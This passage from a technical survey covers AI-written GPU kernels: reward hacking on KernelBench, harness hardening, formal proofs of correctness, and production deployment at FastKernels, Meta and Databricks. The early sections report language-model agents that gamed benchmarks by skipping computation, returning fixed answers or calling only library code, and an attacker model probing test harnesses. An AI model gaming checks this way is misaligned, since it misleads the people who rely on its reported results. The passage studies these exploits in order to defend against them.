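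To find tasks whose output doesn't depend on the input, Zhang and colleagues ran every reference program with three random seeds on each of four kinds of input. They removed the three tasks whose output never changed. They kept three others in which the best kernels achieve speedups of more than 10× by simplifying the algebra, for example by dropping a second average over data that the program has already averaged. Those speedups are real for anyone who runs the original program. But a programmer could get much of the gain by deleting a line of PyTorch, so the simplified program would be a fairer baseline.

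Some kernels are hard to classify even with this distinction. One kernel by Gemini 3 Flash had to scale each of 32 vectors to length 1, then scale the whole set to a combined length of 1. The combined length of 32 vectors of length 1 is √32, so the kernel divided by √32 instead of computing the length. That is correct unless one of the vectors is zero or nearly so. Zhang and colleagues counted it as a hack, although the speedup was only 1.1× and a specialist might make the same simplification after ruling out zero vectors.

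### Audits by language models and people

Hari and colleagues tested how much exploits inflate an agent's results. Their agents worked on 59 KernelBench problems on an H100, with 40 attempts at each. Some used µCUTLASS, a compact language for configuring kernels from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library. Afterwards, the researchers filtered the attempts in three ways:

- A program rejected any kernel that ran more than 10 per cent faster than the hardware limit for 16-bit arithmetic.
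- A language model compared the code with the reference program and an estimate of the work required, then labelled it "No Issues", "Minor Issues" or "Gaming".
- Another program rejected attempts that ran only library kernels.

The filter removed between 7 and 314 attempts per set-up, at most about 13 per cent. (The counts do not fully agree, since another table in the paper lists 345 library-only attempts for one set-up.) The effect on speedups was much larger, because the rejected attempts were often the fastest:

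| Set-up | Mean speedup, filtered | Without the filter | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with µCUTLASS | 1.27× | 2.28× | library-only programs |
| GPT-5.2 with µCUTLASS | 2.85× | 5.34× | exploits |
| GPT-5.2 with µCUTLASS, guided by the hardware limit | 2.79× | 3.57× | exploits |

The first row differs from the other two because its library-only programs gave correct results and were faster, so a user would want them. The only problem is that counting them overstates how well GPT-5-mini writes kernels. In the second row, much of the speedup came from programs that skipped part of the computation or returned a fixed answer.

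Comparing run times with the hardware limit caught few of these. A kernel that leaves out one small step still has to do the matrix multiplication, so its time looks plausible. Telling the model not to cheat didn't reliably help. With such instructions, GPT-5-mini's library-only attempts across four set-ups fell from 536 to 95, but attempts labelled as gaming rose from 97 to 126. Each version was run only once, so that rise may be due to chance.

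They also reviewed the kernels that Sakana had released. For each problem, a language model read the supposedly correct kernels from fastest to slowest until it accepted one. It read 450 kernels and accepted one for 52 of the 57 problems that had any supposedly correct kernels. The accepted kernels had a mean speedup of 1.13×. The model rejected 88 per cent of the kernels it read, but this is not the rate for the whole archive, because it read the fastest kernels first. Five problems on which it rejected every candidate may also account for most of the kernels it read.

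A language model can flag a correct kernel or miss an incorrect one. In the *KernelBench-Verified* audit, both models wrongly flagged the 64-channel kernel. Requiring both models to agree would not have prevented that error, and it would have let through the eight incorrect kernels that only Claude flagged.

Some verdicts depend on how the kernel will be used. Hari and colleagues' reviewer rejected kernels that relabelled a matrix as transposed without moving its data, although this works if the next operation can read that layout. It accepted kernels that stored a copy of the model's weights, which it considered a minor issue, but these kernels would give wrong results if training later changed the weights.

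A participant in a METR kernel-writing challenge reports another false alarm in *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*. The participant changed a standard Triton setting, and the system barred the entry for reward hacking even though the reviewing model's output classed it as legitimate. This is a single case, and the error may come from how the system parsed the review.

### Hardening the harness

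Many exploits work because the new kernel runs in the same process as the code that tests it. A safer harness runs the kernel in a separate process, protects the test files from changes and keeps some inputs hidden. Those inputs must stay hidden throughout a search. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent told which hidden test it failed could adjust its kernel to pass that test without fixing the fault. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in the software that serves a language model, then uses separate processes to measure the model's accuracy and response time, which matter to users.

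Zhong and colleagues automated the search for weak points. One model attacks the harness, and another repairs the fault that the attack exposed. The repair counts only if an honest solution still passes. The attacker can read the harness's code, and tasks share their repairs. The researchers ran this loop on KernelBench's 100 Level 1 tasks, less a few that needed too much memory, with Gemini 3 Flash in both roles. They then tested the harness for one task with stronger models that could not see its code. Some of these attackers received one of 15 published exploits as a hint:

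| Share that passed | Original harness | Hardened harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a hint | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hint | 76% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with a hint | 44% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no hint | 61% | 0% |
| Honest kernels by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% |
| Honest kernels by Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 92% |

The last two figures reflect a correction made after the loop had finished. The loop's final harness rejected every honest kernel as well as every attack. To save time, the researchers had used KernelBench's reference program as the honest solution. That program never calls the PyTorch function that compiles custom CUDA code, so nobody noticed when a repair blocked that function. Afterwards they showed Gemini 3 Flash an honest kernel that had failed, and it relaxed two of the checks. The harness still rejected all the test attacks.

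The zeros also cover only attacks for which the harness reported a speedup of at least 12×, so one that showed 3× would not appear in the table. The attackers got no feedback from the hardened harness, and the attacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended. On Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, the same method cut the success rate of attacks without hints only from 39 to 17 per cent, and the share of honest solutions accepted fell from 76 to 65 per cent.

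### An order for the checks

Human review comes last, so that people read only the few kernels whose results matter most.

1. Before the search starts, remove or repair tasks whose output never changes, and decide whether kernels may call libraries or use lower precision.
2. Trace the source code to confirm that the new kernel runs and does real work. Reject embedded machine code.
3. Run the kernel in its own process, before the reference program, with its own copy of the inputs and no write access to the test files.
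4. Repeat it on identical inputs and compare the outputs. Investigate any difference that atomic additions don't explain.
5. Time it with new inputs at new addresses, wait for all streams and threads, and time the baseline separately.
6. Compare the time with the hardware limit.
7. Test the finished kernel on hidden inputs with different signs, sizes and patterns, and don't report the details to the agent.
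8. Have a language model read every kernel that still shows a speedup. Then have a person read the ones it flags and the fastest of the rest, and run an honest kernel through the same checks to make sure they accept it.

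## Proving a kernel correct

Testing checks a kernel only on the inputs someone tried, while a proof covers every input the specification allows, including shapes and thread timings that nobody thought to test. But a proof establishes only the properties it states, and it applies to a mathematical model of the GPU, so the kernel can still fail because of something the model leaves out.

Someone might want to prove four different things about a kernel:

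- It never reads or writes memory outside its arrays.
- No thread writes to a location while another thread is using it. Such a conflict is called a data race.
- It computes the same function as the reference program, if all numbers are exact.
- Its rounding error stays below a stated limit.

### A proof for adding two arrays

This kernel adds two arrays of n numbers. The comment above it is a specification, slightly simplified from the notation of VerCors, a program that verifies parallel code:

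```
/*@ requires \gtid < n ==> Perm(a[\gtid], read) ** Perm(b[\gtid], read);
    requires \gtid < n ==> Perm(c[\gtid], write);
    ensures  \gtid < n ==> c[\gtid] == a[\gtid] + b[\gtid]; @*/
__global__ void add(float* a, float* b, float* c, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}
```

Here `\gtid` is the thread's index, the same number as `i`, and `==>` means "implies". A full specification would add that each array has n elements, that `c` doesn't overlap the other two, and that the launch starts at least n threads.

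**Memory access.** The index is never negative, and the `if` keeps it below n, so every access falls inside the arrays. Without the `if`, adding 1,000 numbers in blocks of 256 would start 1,024 threads, and the last 24 would write past the end of `c`. A test that compares the 1,000 results would not detect those writes.

To rule out conflicts between threads, VerCors gives each memory location a total permission of 1. A thread needs all of it to write and any fraction of it to read, so while one thread can write to a location, no other thread can read or write it. For this kernel, VerCors has to show that no two threads have the same index. With D threads per block, thread t of block k has the index kD + t, where t is less than D. Dividing the index by D gives k with remainder t, so each index belongs to only one thread.

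To establish equivalence with the reference, `c = a + b`, the proof must show that c[j] = a[j] + b[j] for every j from 0 to n − 1. If there are at least n threads, each j has its own thread, which writes this sum. With fewer threads, the kernel would still have no illegal accesses or conflicts, but some results would be missing.

Rounding changes the result of one FP32 addition by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, unless the addition overflows. PyTorch does the same single addition, so its result is identical to the kernel's. In a matrix product, the rounding error also depends on the order of the additions and the number format of the running total, so a useful limit on the error is much harder to prove.

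### ProofWright

Writing VerCors annotations takes an expert, so *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. VerCors turns the annotated kernel into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that tries to prove them. If the proof fails, the error message is returned to the model, which tries again. A wrong annotation can't make VerCors accept an unsafe kernel, but it can limit the proof to certain launches, such as those with blocks of exactly 256 threads.

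The researchers tried this on kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for the 100 KernelBench Level 1 tasks. VerCors proved 74 of them free of illegal accesses and conflicts. Language models have little VerCors code to learn from, and with documentation and ten worked examples the model managed only 13 kernels. A guide that the model wrote for itself and updated after each success accounted for the rest. The solver was the main obstacle in another 17 cases. It can fail on a correct kernel when index calculations multiply two variables, and a trivial change to the code may then make it succeed.

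Proving equivalence was much harder. A fixed program first translates the PyTorch code into definitions for Rocq, a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step). The language model describes the CUDA kernel in Rocq and proves that the description matches the PyTorch definitions. The model then turns the description into `ensures` lines, which VerCors checks against the kernel itself. This worked for 14 kernels, all simple operations, such as ReLU, in which each thread computes one output. It didn't work for sums that several threads compute together.

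### Lean and VerCors

ProofWright relies on a language model to describe the kernel correctly. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) uses two fixed programs instead. One translates the PyTorch code into Lean, another proof assistant. The other translates the CUDA kernel and replaces its parallel threads with a sequential loop. A solver then tries to prove that the two translations match, and if it fails, a language model writes the proof. Replacing the threads with a loop is valid only if the threads don't conflict, so VerCors must prove that separately, again using annotations written by a language model.

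The researchers chose 30 KernelBench tasks that their translator could handle and allowed the models up to five attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 produced an equivalence proof for all 30 tasks and a VerCors proof for 23, with both for 22. GPT-5.6 Terra produced an equivalence proof for 18 and a VerCors proof for 23, with both for 11. Most of the missing VerCors proofs were for matrix multiplications, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that those kernels were unsafe. One of Opus 5's kernels was safe from the start, but VerCors accepted it only after the model wrote down the array sizes.

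### LARK

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, do the whole proof in Lean. Their system, published in November, accepts kernels in CUDA, in HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA) and in PTX, the assembly-like language into which NVIDIA's compiler translates CUDA. A fixed program converts the kernel into Lean, instruction by instruction. The proof then has three steps:

1. LARK generates a proof that no two threads conflict between one barrier and the next. If it can't, a language model tries.
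2. A language model groups the instructions into larger segments, such as a loop over tiles, and proves that the grouping changes nothing.
3. A language model proves that the segments compute what the PyTorch program does.

The second step is included because a PTX matrix multiplication takes hundreds of lines that operate on single registers, while the PyTorch version is one line that operates on whole matrices. When the researchers skipped this step for an attention kernel, the whole proof used 29 per cent more input tokens.

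GLM 5.3 proved PTX kernels correct for 10 of 12 single operations, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for all five fused operations, including attention. Two smaller models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, succeeded only on the three simplest operations. With GLM 5.3, a proof cost about $73 on average, including failed attempts, which is more than 200 times the cost of writing a kernel with CudaForge.

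On an H100, the 17 PTX kernels tested, 15 of which have a proof, averaged 2.6 times the speed of `torch.compile`. But each takes 11 microseconds or less, so fixed overheads may account for much of the difference.

| | ProofWright | Lean and VerCors | LARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What translates the kernel for the equivalence proof | a language model | a fixed program | a fixed program |
| Numbers in that proof | exact | FP32 | exact |
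| No illegal memory access | 74 of 100 | 23 of 30 | not proved |
| No conflicts between threads | 74 of 100 | 23 of 30 | part of every proof |
| Equivalence | 14 of 100 | 30 of 30 (Opus 5) | 10 of 12 single operations (GLM 5.3), 5 of 5 fused (Opus 5.5) |
| Time or cost | about 3 minutes per kernel | about 18 minutes per task (Opus 5) | about $73 per proof (GLM 5.3) |

The success rates come from different tasks, so they don't rank the systems. None of the three proves a limit on rounding error.

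### Errors that tests had missed

Verification has found real errors in kernels that had passed their tests, but most of the published examples are harmless in practice. ProofWright's main example is a sigmoid kernel written by GPT-4.1. The kernel processes numbers in groups of four, and threads from several blocks can write the same results for the numbers left over at the end. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer didn't detect this. In the paper's code, however, this happens only if each block has one or two threads, which would be very unusual for a kernel launch, and the threads would still write the same values.

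Zhang and colleagues tried LARK on ten kernels from open-source projects such as vLLM, which serves language models. LARK proved nine correct and rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel from the project llm.c, because one thread can read a number while another is writing it. The kernel never uses that number, so its output is still right. After a one-line repair, Opus 5.5 proved this kernel correct too. But the proofs don't quite apply to the original software, because the researchers had adapted all ten kernels and changed the behaviour of nine. For instance, they took a kernel for 4-bit weights and removed the conversion from 4 bits.

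The researchers also planted 42 faults in kernels that LARK had proved correct, and it rejected every faulty version. This is some evidence that LARK doesn't accept wrong kernels. A rejection on its own is weak evidence of a fault, since LARK also rejects correct kernels it fails to prove.

In Browne and colleagues' study, the differences between kernels and their references were subtle. One ReLU kernel by Opus 5 returned negative zero where PyTorch returns positive zero, and an ordinary test treats the two as equal. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax kernel used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference keeps it. The proof failed in all five attempts, but the kernel would have passed a test without NaN among its inputs.

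Two automatic checkers have found errors without needing a language model to write proofs. *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) describes one for PyTorch and Triton programs without loops. The checker proved 16 KernelBench kernels equivalent to their references and found faults in two that had passed numerical tests. One fault was a constant with too few digits, which caused an error about a hundredth the size of the usual tolerance.

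*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a tool that checks whether two PTX programs are equivalent. Volta took about 46 seconds to prove the equivalence of the Stanford convolution kernel that was 1.80 times as fast as PyTorch. The researchers also found that a kernel can read past the end of an array in shared memory without crashing or triggering a Compute Sanitizer error. On the GPUs they tried, these reads returned zeros, but on later chips they may not.

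Volta also rejected three kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. They rely on the threads of a warp staying in step without explicit synchronisation, which newer NVIDIA chips don't guarantee. This error is more serious because a kernel that has it can pass every test on one chip and fail on a newer one.

### What still has to be trusted

The Lean proof by Browne and colleagues applies to the sequential program that their translator produces from the CUDA code. If the translator makes an error, the proof is about a different kernel. LARK reduces this risk by converting its version of the kernel back into text and requiring an exact match with the original.

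A verifier will not catch a mistake that is in both the kernel and its specification. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a language model wrote ReLU as x + |x|/2 instead of (x + |x|)/2 in both, so x = 2 gives 3 instead of 2. A test with a single positive number would catch this. A proof also does not help if the task is badly designed. If the reference program always returns zero, a kernel that just writes zeros is provably equivalent to it.

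If a proof treats numbers as exact, a softmax kernel that doesn't subtract the largest input counts as correct, even though it can overflow on a real GPU. So does a kernel whose FP16 total gets stuck at 2,048. Browne and colleagues avoid this problem by using FP32, but their specification fixes the order of additions, so a fast kernel that splits a long sum among threads would fail even if its result were just as accurate. They also have to assume that PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential function.

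A proof about CUDA code assumes that NVIDIA's compiler translates it correctly. Volta and LARK can check the PTX code instead, so they don't have to assume that the translation into PTX is correct. They still rely on NVIDIA's software to turn PTX into machine code correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested their Lean definition of each instruction against a real GPU and found that they had defined one exponential instruction as eˣ when the chip computes 2ˣ. Without that test, LARK could have proved a wrong kernel correct. LARK also assumes unlimited memory, so it can't rule out accesses beyond the end of an array.

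### Kernels beyond current tools

Verification tools can't handle most of the fastest kernels. VerCors doesn't support Tensor Cores, the GPU's matrix units. Volta and LARK support the older Tensor Core instructions, but LARK rejects the newer ones, which a kernel needs to get near the H100's peak speed. Neither Volta nor LARK can handle asynchronous copying, which loads the next tile while the chip works on the current one. In the LARK study, the batched matrix multiplication in PTX ran at 0.77 times the speed of NVIDIA's library, which uses both features.

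LARK also rejects atomic additions, BF16 and 8-bit numbers, all common in software for large language models. Volta requires every array size in advance, so each proof covers only one set of shapes. None of the tasks used to test the three systems includes a backward pass.

### Routine proof or better tests

In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) argue that every AI-generated kernel should come with a formal proof, and that this is now practical. Language models wrote nearly all of the paper's verified kernels for the 100 Level 1 tasks, using Kuiper, a framework for writing GPU programs together with their proofs. The models did not have to prove existing CUDA code correct, so they could write kernels in a form that was easier to verify.

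Costs may also fall. Browne and colleagues' system started each task with an empty library of proved facts, so the models had to prove the same simple fact about writing to an array in more than fifty runs. A shared library would avoid this repetition. A kernel may run for months on thousands of GPUs, so even $73 is a small price for ruling out a rare conflict between threads that would be very hard to reproduce.

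The argument for concentrating on tests is that they take little work and can be used on any kernel, including those that use the newest instructions. In the studies by Du and colleagues and by Sarkar, better test inputs caught nearly all the known faults. A proof over exact numbers can't catch precision faults, so a team that writes one still has to test for rounding errors.

For most kernels today, improving the tests is probably more worthwhile than proving the kernel correct. Proofs are most useful for ruling out conflicts between threads and illegal memory accesses, which even careful tests can miss because these errors can depend on timing or on the chip. Those proofs are also the quickest, taking a few minutes per kernel. A full equivalence proof makes sense for a kernel that many people will use unchanged for a long time, if the tools support its instructions.

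## Putting generated kernels into production

A kernel that passes its tests has usually run alone, on inputs the testers chose. In a service, it has to work inside an engine, the program that loads a model, groups users' requests into batches and often divides the work among several GPUs. Many good kernels fail there. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels from five agents in complete models. Four of the agents had average speedups of 1.6× to 6.6× on separate kernels, but the speedup for complete models was at most 1.25×. Only 20 per cent of the kernel sets worked without changes.

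Most measurements for the steps below come from FastKernels, a benchmark by the data company Snowflake and two universities. Meta and the data company Databricks have described their own systems.

| Step | What it involves | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The kernel takes the same arguments and data layouts as the code it replaces | Oliaro and colleagues built 384 tasks this way |
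| Real inputs | The kernel works on shapes and values recorded in real use | Oliaro and colleagues counted failures; Meta tests on production shapes |
| Compiler | The kernel works with `torch.compile` and CUDA graphs | Oliaro and colleagues counted failures |
| Whole model | The model's output stays as good as before | Oliaro and colleagues tested 11 models |
| Limited release | A small share of requests uses the kernel first | None from Meta or Databricks |
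| Monitoring | Engineers watch speed, errors and output quality | None from Meta or Databricks |
| Fallback | The old code runs wherever the new kernel is slower or fails | Meta describes its method but not how often it is needed |
| Maintenance | Engineers repeat the tests when the software, model or chip changes | Oliaro and colleagues measured how fast the baselines improve |

### Interfaces and real inputs

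One way to install a new kernel is to swap it in when an engine calls the old one. FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models, selects which kernel to run when an engine calls it for an operation such as attention. FlashInfer-Bench's substitution tool, FIApply, inserts the generated kernel at that point. Oliaro and colleagues point out that this works only for operations that go through FlashInfer.

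FastKernels instead replaces modules, the larger blocks of PyTorch code that engines are built from. Each task takes nearly the same arguments as the matching module in vLLM or another production library, so installing a kernel mostly means swapping one file for another. The 384 tasks come from 47 model architectures, including language models, image generators, robot controllers and recommendation systems. They consist of 108 single operations, 155 fused operations, 74 complete layers and 47 whole models. The larger tasks call the smaller ones, as they would in an engine. By contrast, BackendBench, a 2025 suite that tests how well language models and people write PyTorch's operations, covers single operations on one GPU.

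To find realistic shapes, the researchers ran 11 of the models on public data, such as real chat conversations, and recorded every call to a module. Merging identical calls reduced the 12.4 million recorded calls to 87,700 distinct cases. The harness tests up to five cases per operation, starting with the smallest, median and largest, for a total of 582 cases.

For some operations, the input's values matter as much as its shape. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the input determines which specialised parts, called experts, do the most work. In one such layer with 128 experts, random numbers spread the work almost evenly. Random words concentrated it, but only four of the 16 busiest experts were also among the 16 busiest for real requests. A kernel tuned on either kind of random input could be slow in service. FastKernels can replay recorded inputs for operations like this.

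### Kernels that fail together

The five agents were Dr. Kernel, a small trained model; Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI; and KDA and AKO, two systems that direct such agents through longer searches. Claude Code, KDA and AKO used Claude Opus 5 to write kernels, and Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol. Together they spent about 6,900 agent-hours on a B200. The median time per operation was six to 12 hours for the three Claude-based agents. The baseline was the expert-written kernel that production software already uses.

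A kernel counted as a winner if it was correct and at least as fast as this baseline. The agents produced 71 winning kernels for complete layers, each tested with the standard modules underneath it. When the researchers also switched on the agents' own winning kernels for the smaller operations, 26 of the 71 (37 per cent) gave wrong results, including 13 of Codex's 18. Two kernels can each stay within the tolerance while their combined error exceeds it. A layer kernel may also depend on a detail of the standard module that the replacement handles differently.

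Combining kernels can also reduce a speedup. Claude Code's kernel for the main part of YOLOv10, a program that detects objects in images, was 30.3 times as fast as the baseline when used alone but only 7.2 times as fast when combined with the agent's other kernels.

Writing the kernels in order avoids many of these failures. In a second round, the researchers kept the winning kernels for single operations unchanged and had the agents write fused operations on top of them, then layers on top of both. This produced 80 correct winning layer kernels, compared with 45 when the researchers combined the separate winners.

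### Crashes in the complete model

Each agent therefore had one set of kernels written separately and another written in order. Installing both sets in all 11 models gave 110 trials. The model ran correctly in 22 of them, and 72 of the other 88 ended in a crash.

The researchers then removed faulty kernels one at a time until the model worked or they ran out of attempts. They identified a cause for 245 removals, counting a kernel once for each model it failed in:

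| Cause | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed on inputs from the running engine | 127 | 52% |
| Conflicted with the compiler | 84 | 34% |
| Gave wrong results | 27 | 11% |
| Could not be loaded | 4 | 2% |
| Never finished | 3 | 1% |

Compiler conflicts arise because `torch.compile` has to trace the model's code before optimising it. Some kernels called C++ code directly, which the compiler could not trace. Others assumed a fixed batch size, although an engine's batch size changes from one step to the next. Neither fault shows up when a harness runs the kernel on its own.

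Wrong results are rarer but harder to notice. One set of kernels passed every individual test, yet made the image generator FLUX produce pictures containing only texture. Another set filled the output of Oasis, a model that simulates the game Minecraft, with NaN (not-a-number) values.

These failure rates probably overstate the difficulty for a team that lets its agents test kernels in the complete model. The agents in this study could run the kernel tests while they worked, but the researchers installed the kernels in complete models only afterwards. An agent that saw the crash messages could probably have fixed many of the faults. AMD's *GEAK v4* describes a newer version of the company's kernel agent that can start from a running vLLM or SGLang service (SGLang is another engine for language models), look for the slowest parts and test its new kernels in the same service.

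### Telling an error from normal variation

Comparing two complete models is harder than comparing two kernels, because even a harmless difference in rounding can change the rest of a language model's answer. Oliaro and colleagues therefore give the original model's answer to both the original and the new version, and check at each position whether both would choose the same next word. The discrepancy, d, is the share of positions where they disagree. For other types of model they use other measures, such as how well the boxes around detected objects overlap.

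Even two runs of the original model can disagree, because the compiler may choose different kernels each time. To measure this, the researchers run the original again in a fresh process with no saved compiler choices. They set a threshold g that 95 per cent of the samples in this repeat run stay below, with a minimum of 0.001. A discrepancy of up to g counts as normal variation and scores 1. Above g, the score is

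(0.5 − d) / (0.5 − g),

which falls to 0 when d reaches 0.5. A model passes if its average score is at least 0.9.

For Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, g was 0.018. One of AKO's kernel sets had an average discrepancy of 0.006, well within normal variation. If every sample had a discrepancy of 0.1, the score would be 0.83 and the model would fail.

The pass mark is fairly generous, since under this formula Llama's output could differ from the original on more than 6 per cent of its words and still pass. In GPT-OSS, a larger language model, the repeat run showed no measurable difference, but KDA's kernels changed about 1.4 per cent of the word choices and passed. Some of those changes may be harmless, since two words can be equally good. The test measures how much the output changed, not whether it got worse, so a company would also need to check the model's accuracy on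 real tasks.

OpenFold3, which predicts protein shapes, needed a different method because its repeat run produced bit-for-bit identical output. The researchers made a small, harmless change to the precision of its matrix multiplications and used the resulting variation in output as the threshold.

### From 6.5× to 1.15×

These are the results for the kernels that the agents wrote separately:

| Agent | Speedup on layers, tested alone | Models that worked with all kernels | Models that worked after removals | Speedup of the working models |
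|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97× | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0.98× |
| Claude Code | 4.74× | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1.09× |
| KDA | 3.05× | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 1.13× |
| AKO | 6.48× | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.15× |
| Codex | 2.92× | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0.96× |

The highest figure, 1.25×, is for the kernels that AKO wrote in order. It excludes the two models that AKO's kernels broke, and it averages two different gains. Single requests and small batches finished 1.44 times as fast, but the models processed only 1.08 times as much work per second. The throughput gain matters more to a company that keeps its GPUs fully loaded.

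Part of the loss comes from removing faulty kernels, and part from the time a model spends on operations the new kernels don't replace. Speedups were largest where the new kernels replaced the operations that took up most of the running time, reaching up to 2.2× on YOLOv10 and 1.7× on OpenFold3. Language-model services stayed within 6 per cent of their original speed. Engineers have already tuned these services heavily, and the engines that run them use CUDA graphs to avoid launch delays, so a kernel that gains speed mainly by reducing the number of launches may add little.

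SyFI found a similar pattern with VibeServe, a system of agents that writes a complete engine for one model, chip and type of use. In six case studies, the generated engines only matched vLLM and SGLang on a common, well-tuned set-up, but reached speedups of 1.69× to 6.27× on other set-ups.

Ranking the agents by tests of separate kernels would also have led to the wrong choice. Claude Code matched or beat KDA on those tests, but KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in six. KDA uses the same Claude model but adds a planning stage before it writes a kernel and a review by GPT-5.6 Sol afterwards. For production use, these extra steps evidently mattered more than a faster kernel. KDA took about 2,500 agent-hours, compared with 1,760 for Claude Code.

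All these tests ran in the benchmark's own engine. Its speed is close to that of the production software for most models, but new problems could still appear when a kernel runs in vLLM itself.

### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta uses KernelEvolve to write kernels for the models that choose which advertisements to show. It supports NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, CPUs and MTIA, Meta's own AI chip. An engineer specifies an operation, a chip and a performance goal, and the system searches for a kernel that meets these requirements.

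The search builds a tree in which each kernel branches from the one it revises. A correct kernel's score is its speedup over compiled PyTorch, and a kernel that fails scores 0. The search program can extend the best branch every time, or use Monte Carlo tree search, which also tries branches it has explored less. The prompt for a revision can include the history of the kernels before it, the results of other revisions of the same parent, both or neither. Leaving out the history lets the model start fresh when the search is stuck. In a 300-step search for a convolution kernel, the final version was more than three times as fast as the first drafts.

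The system also has a store of more than 100 documents, sorted into rules, general advice and facts about each chip. The rules forbid shortcuts such as wrapping an existing library routine. After each test, the system uses the profiler's results to choose which documents to give the model next. If memory access is limiting a kernel on an H100, for example, it retrieves documents about that chip's shared memory and its unit for copying large blocks of data. The system adds successful methods to the store for later searches.

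The store matters most for MTIA, a chip that only Meta uses, because commercial language models were not trained on its documentation. Unless the store supplies that documentation, the models write ordinary GPU code, which either doesn't compile for MTIA or gives wrong results. The documentation also lets them use the chip's special features, such as looking up the value of GELU in a table instead of calculating it.

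Meta tested the system on 160 basic PyTorch operations, such as addition and cosine, on NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI350 and the third version of MTIA. All 480 kernels were correct, but correct kernels were not always fast. In the six search histories that *KernelEvolve* includes, four kernels were faster than compiled PyTorch, but the best addition kernel reached only 0.70× its speed. The system also solved all 250 KernelBench tasks. Meta wrote in an engineering blog post that all of these kernels were faster than PyTorch, while the paper reports only that they were correct.

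On operations from Meta's own models, the reported speedups range from 1.25× to 17×. Many of these are the best result for an operation, and other conditions gave much less:

| Operation | Reported speedup | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, backward pass, on MTIA | 17× | not given |
| Shorten users' activity histories | 9.8× | 1.4× to 2.0× when there is something to remove |
| Sort numbers into ranges, on MTIA | 9.3× | 2.3× to 3.1× on the newer MTIA |
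| One-dimensional convolution, on MTIA | 6.5× | 2.3× on an H100 |
| Replace ID numbers with table positions, on MTIA | 4.1× | 0.8× to 1.4× on the newer MTIA |
| Two fused matrix multiplications | 4.0× | close to 1× with many input features |
| Fused feedforward block | 2.5× | 1.2× to 1.4× with large batches |
| Search an index | 1.25× | not given |

Here too, the speedup depends on the baseline. Engineers often speed up a one-dimensional convolution by treating it as a two-dimensional one, for which NVIDIA has a better routine. The generated kernel's speedup on the H100 falls from 2.3× to 1.6× when measured against that version.

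Meta has also reported gains for complete models. In April 2026 it announced that KernelEvolve had increased the inference throughput of Andromeda, an advertising model, on NVIDIA GPUs by more than 60 per cent over a version that already used `torch.compile` and NVIDIA's libraries. That gain is much larger than any agent's average in FastKernels, but it comes from one model that Meta chose to report, and advertising models contain many unusual operations that no library covers. Meta has not published a breakdown by kernel.

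### Supplying a missing kernel

A missing kernel can be worse than a slow one because it can prevent a whole model from running on a chip. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare their input data. One of them replaces long ID numbers with their positions in a table. If the table contains 100, 200 and 300, the inputs 100, 300 and 999 become 1, 3 and 0, where 0 means "not found". The arithmetic is trivial, but the second version of Meta's MTIA chip lacked several of the PyTorch operations needed for this lookup.

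If even one such operation has no kernel, the engineers must delay the launch or prepare the data on separate CPU servers, since the CPUs in the accelerator servers have too little spare capacity. Using separate servers adds network delay, and Meta's advertising service has less than 100 milliseconds to respond.

Meta measured the delay for one model on MTIA. When the program making the request prepared the data, 99 per cent of calls to the model took at most 61 milliseconds. When a separate group of CPU servers prepared it, the figure was 97 milliseconds. The 61 milliseconds apparently exclude the preparation, which can take up to 16 milliseconds, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Meta attributes 10 to 20 milliseconds to the extra network traffic, which a kernel that prepares the data on the accelerator would remove.

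A generated kernel can be valuable even if it is no faster than the code it replaces. For a small batch on the older MTIA, the ID kernel ran at only 0.78 times the speed of the PyTorch version, which had to use the CPU for the missing operations. But once every operation has a kernel, the whole model can run on one chip. Benchmark speedup scores don't measure this benefit, because every benchmark task comes with a reference program that already runs.

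### Who checks and approves the kernels

KernelEvolve compares each kernel's output with that of the PyTorch version on inputs of several sizes, including sizes from production. The allowed difference depends on the number format. For the convolution, it was 0.0001 plus 0.05 per cent of the correct value. Meta's blog post calls this check "bitwise accuracy", but the method in the paper allows small differences.

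Neither account names the person or team that approves a kernel for production. The paper lists automatic deployment as future work, which suggests that engineers still take the final step. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026), which describes the larger system that uses KernelEvolve, mentions human oversight "at key strategic decision points", but this refers to experiments with advertising models, not to kernel approval.

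Databricks gives more detail about testing but not about approval. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin, September 2026) describes Proteus, the company's system for writing a separate kernel for each input size. The team's first problem was that the harness often measured the wrong thing. One kernel reused compiled code from an earlier attempt. Another replayed its launches as a CUDA graph while the baseline launched each kernel separately. A third was fast only on the sizes it had been given.

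Proteus now checks a kernel in this order:

1. It examines the source code and compiles it, after clearing anything left from earlier attempts.
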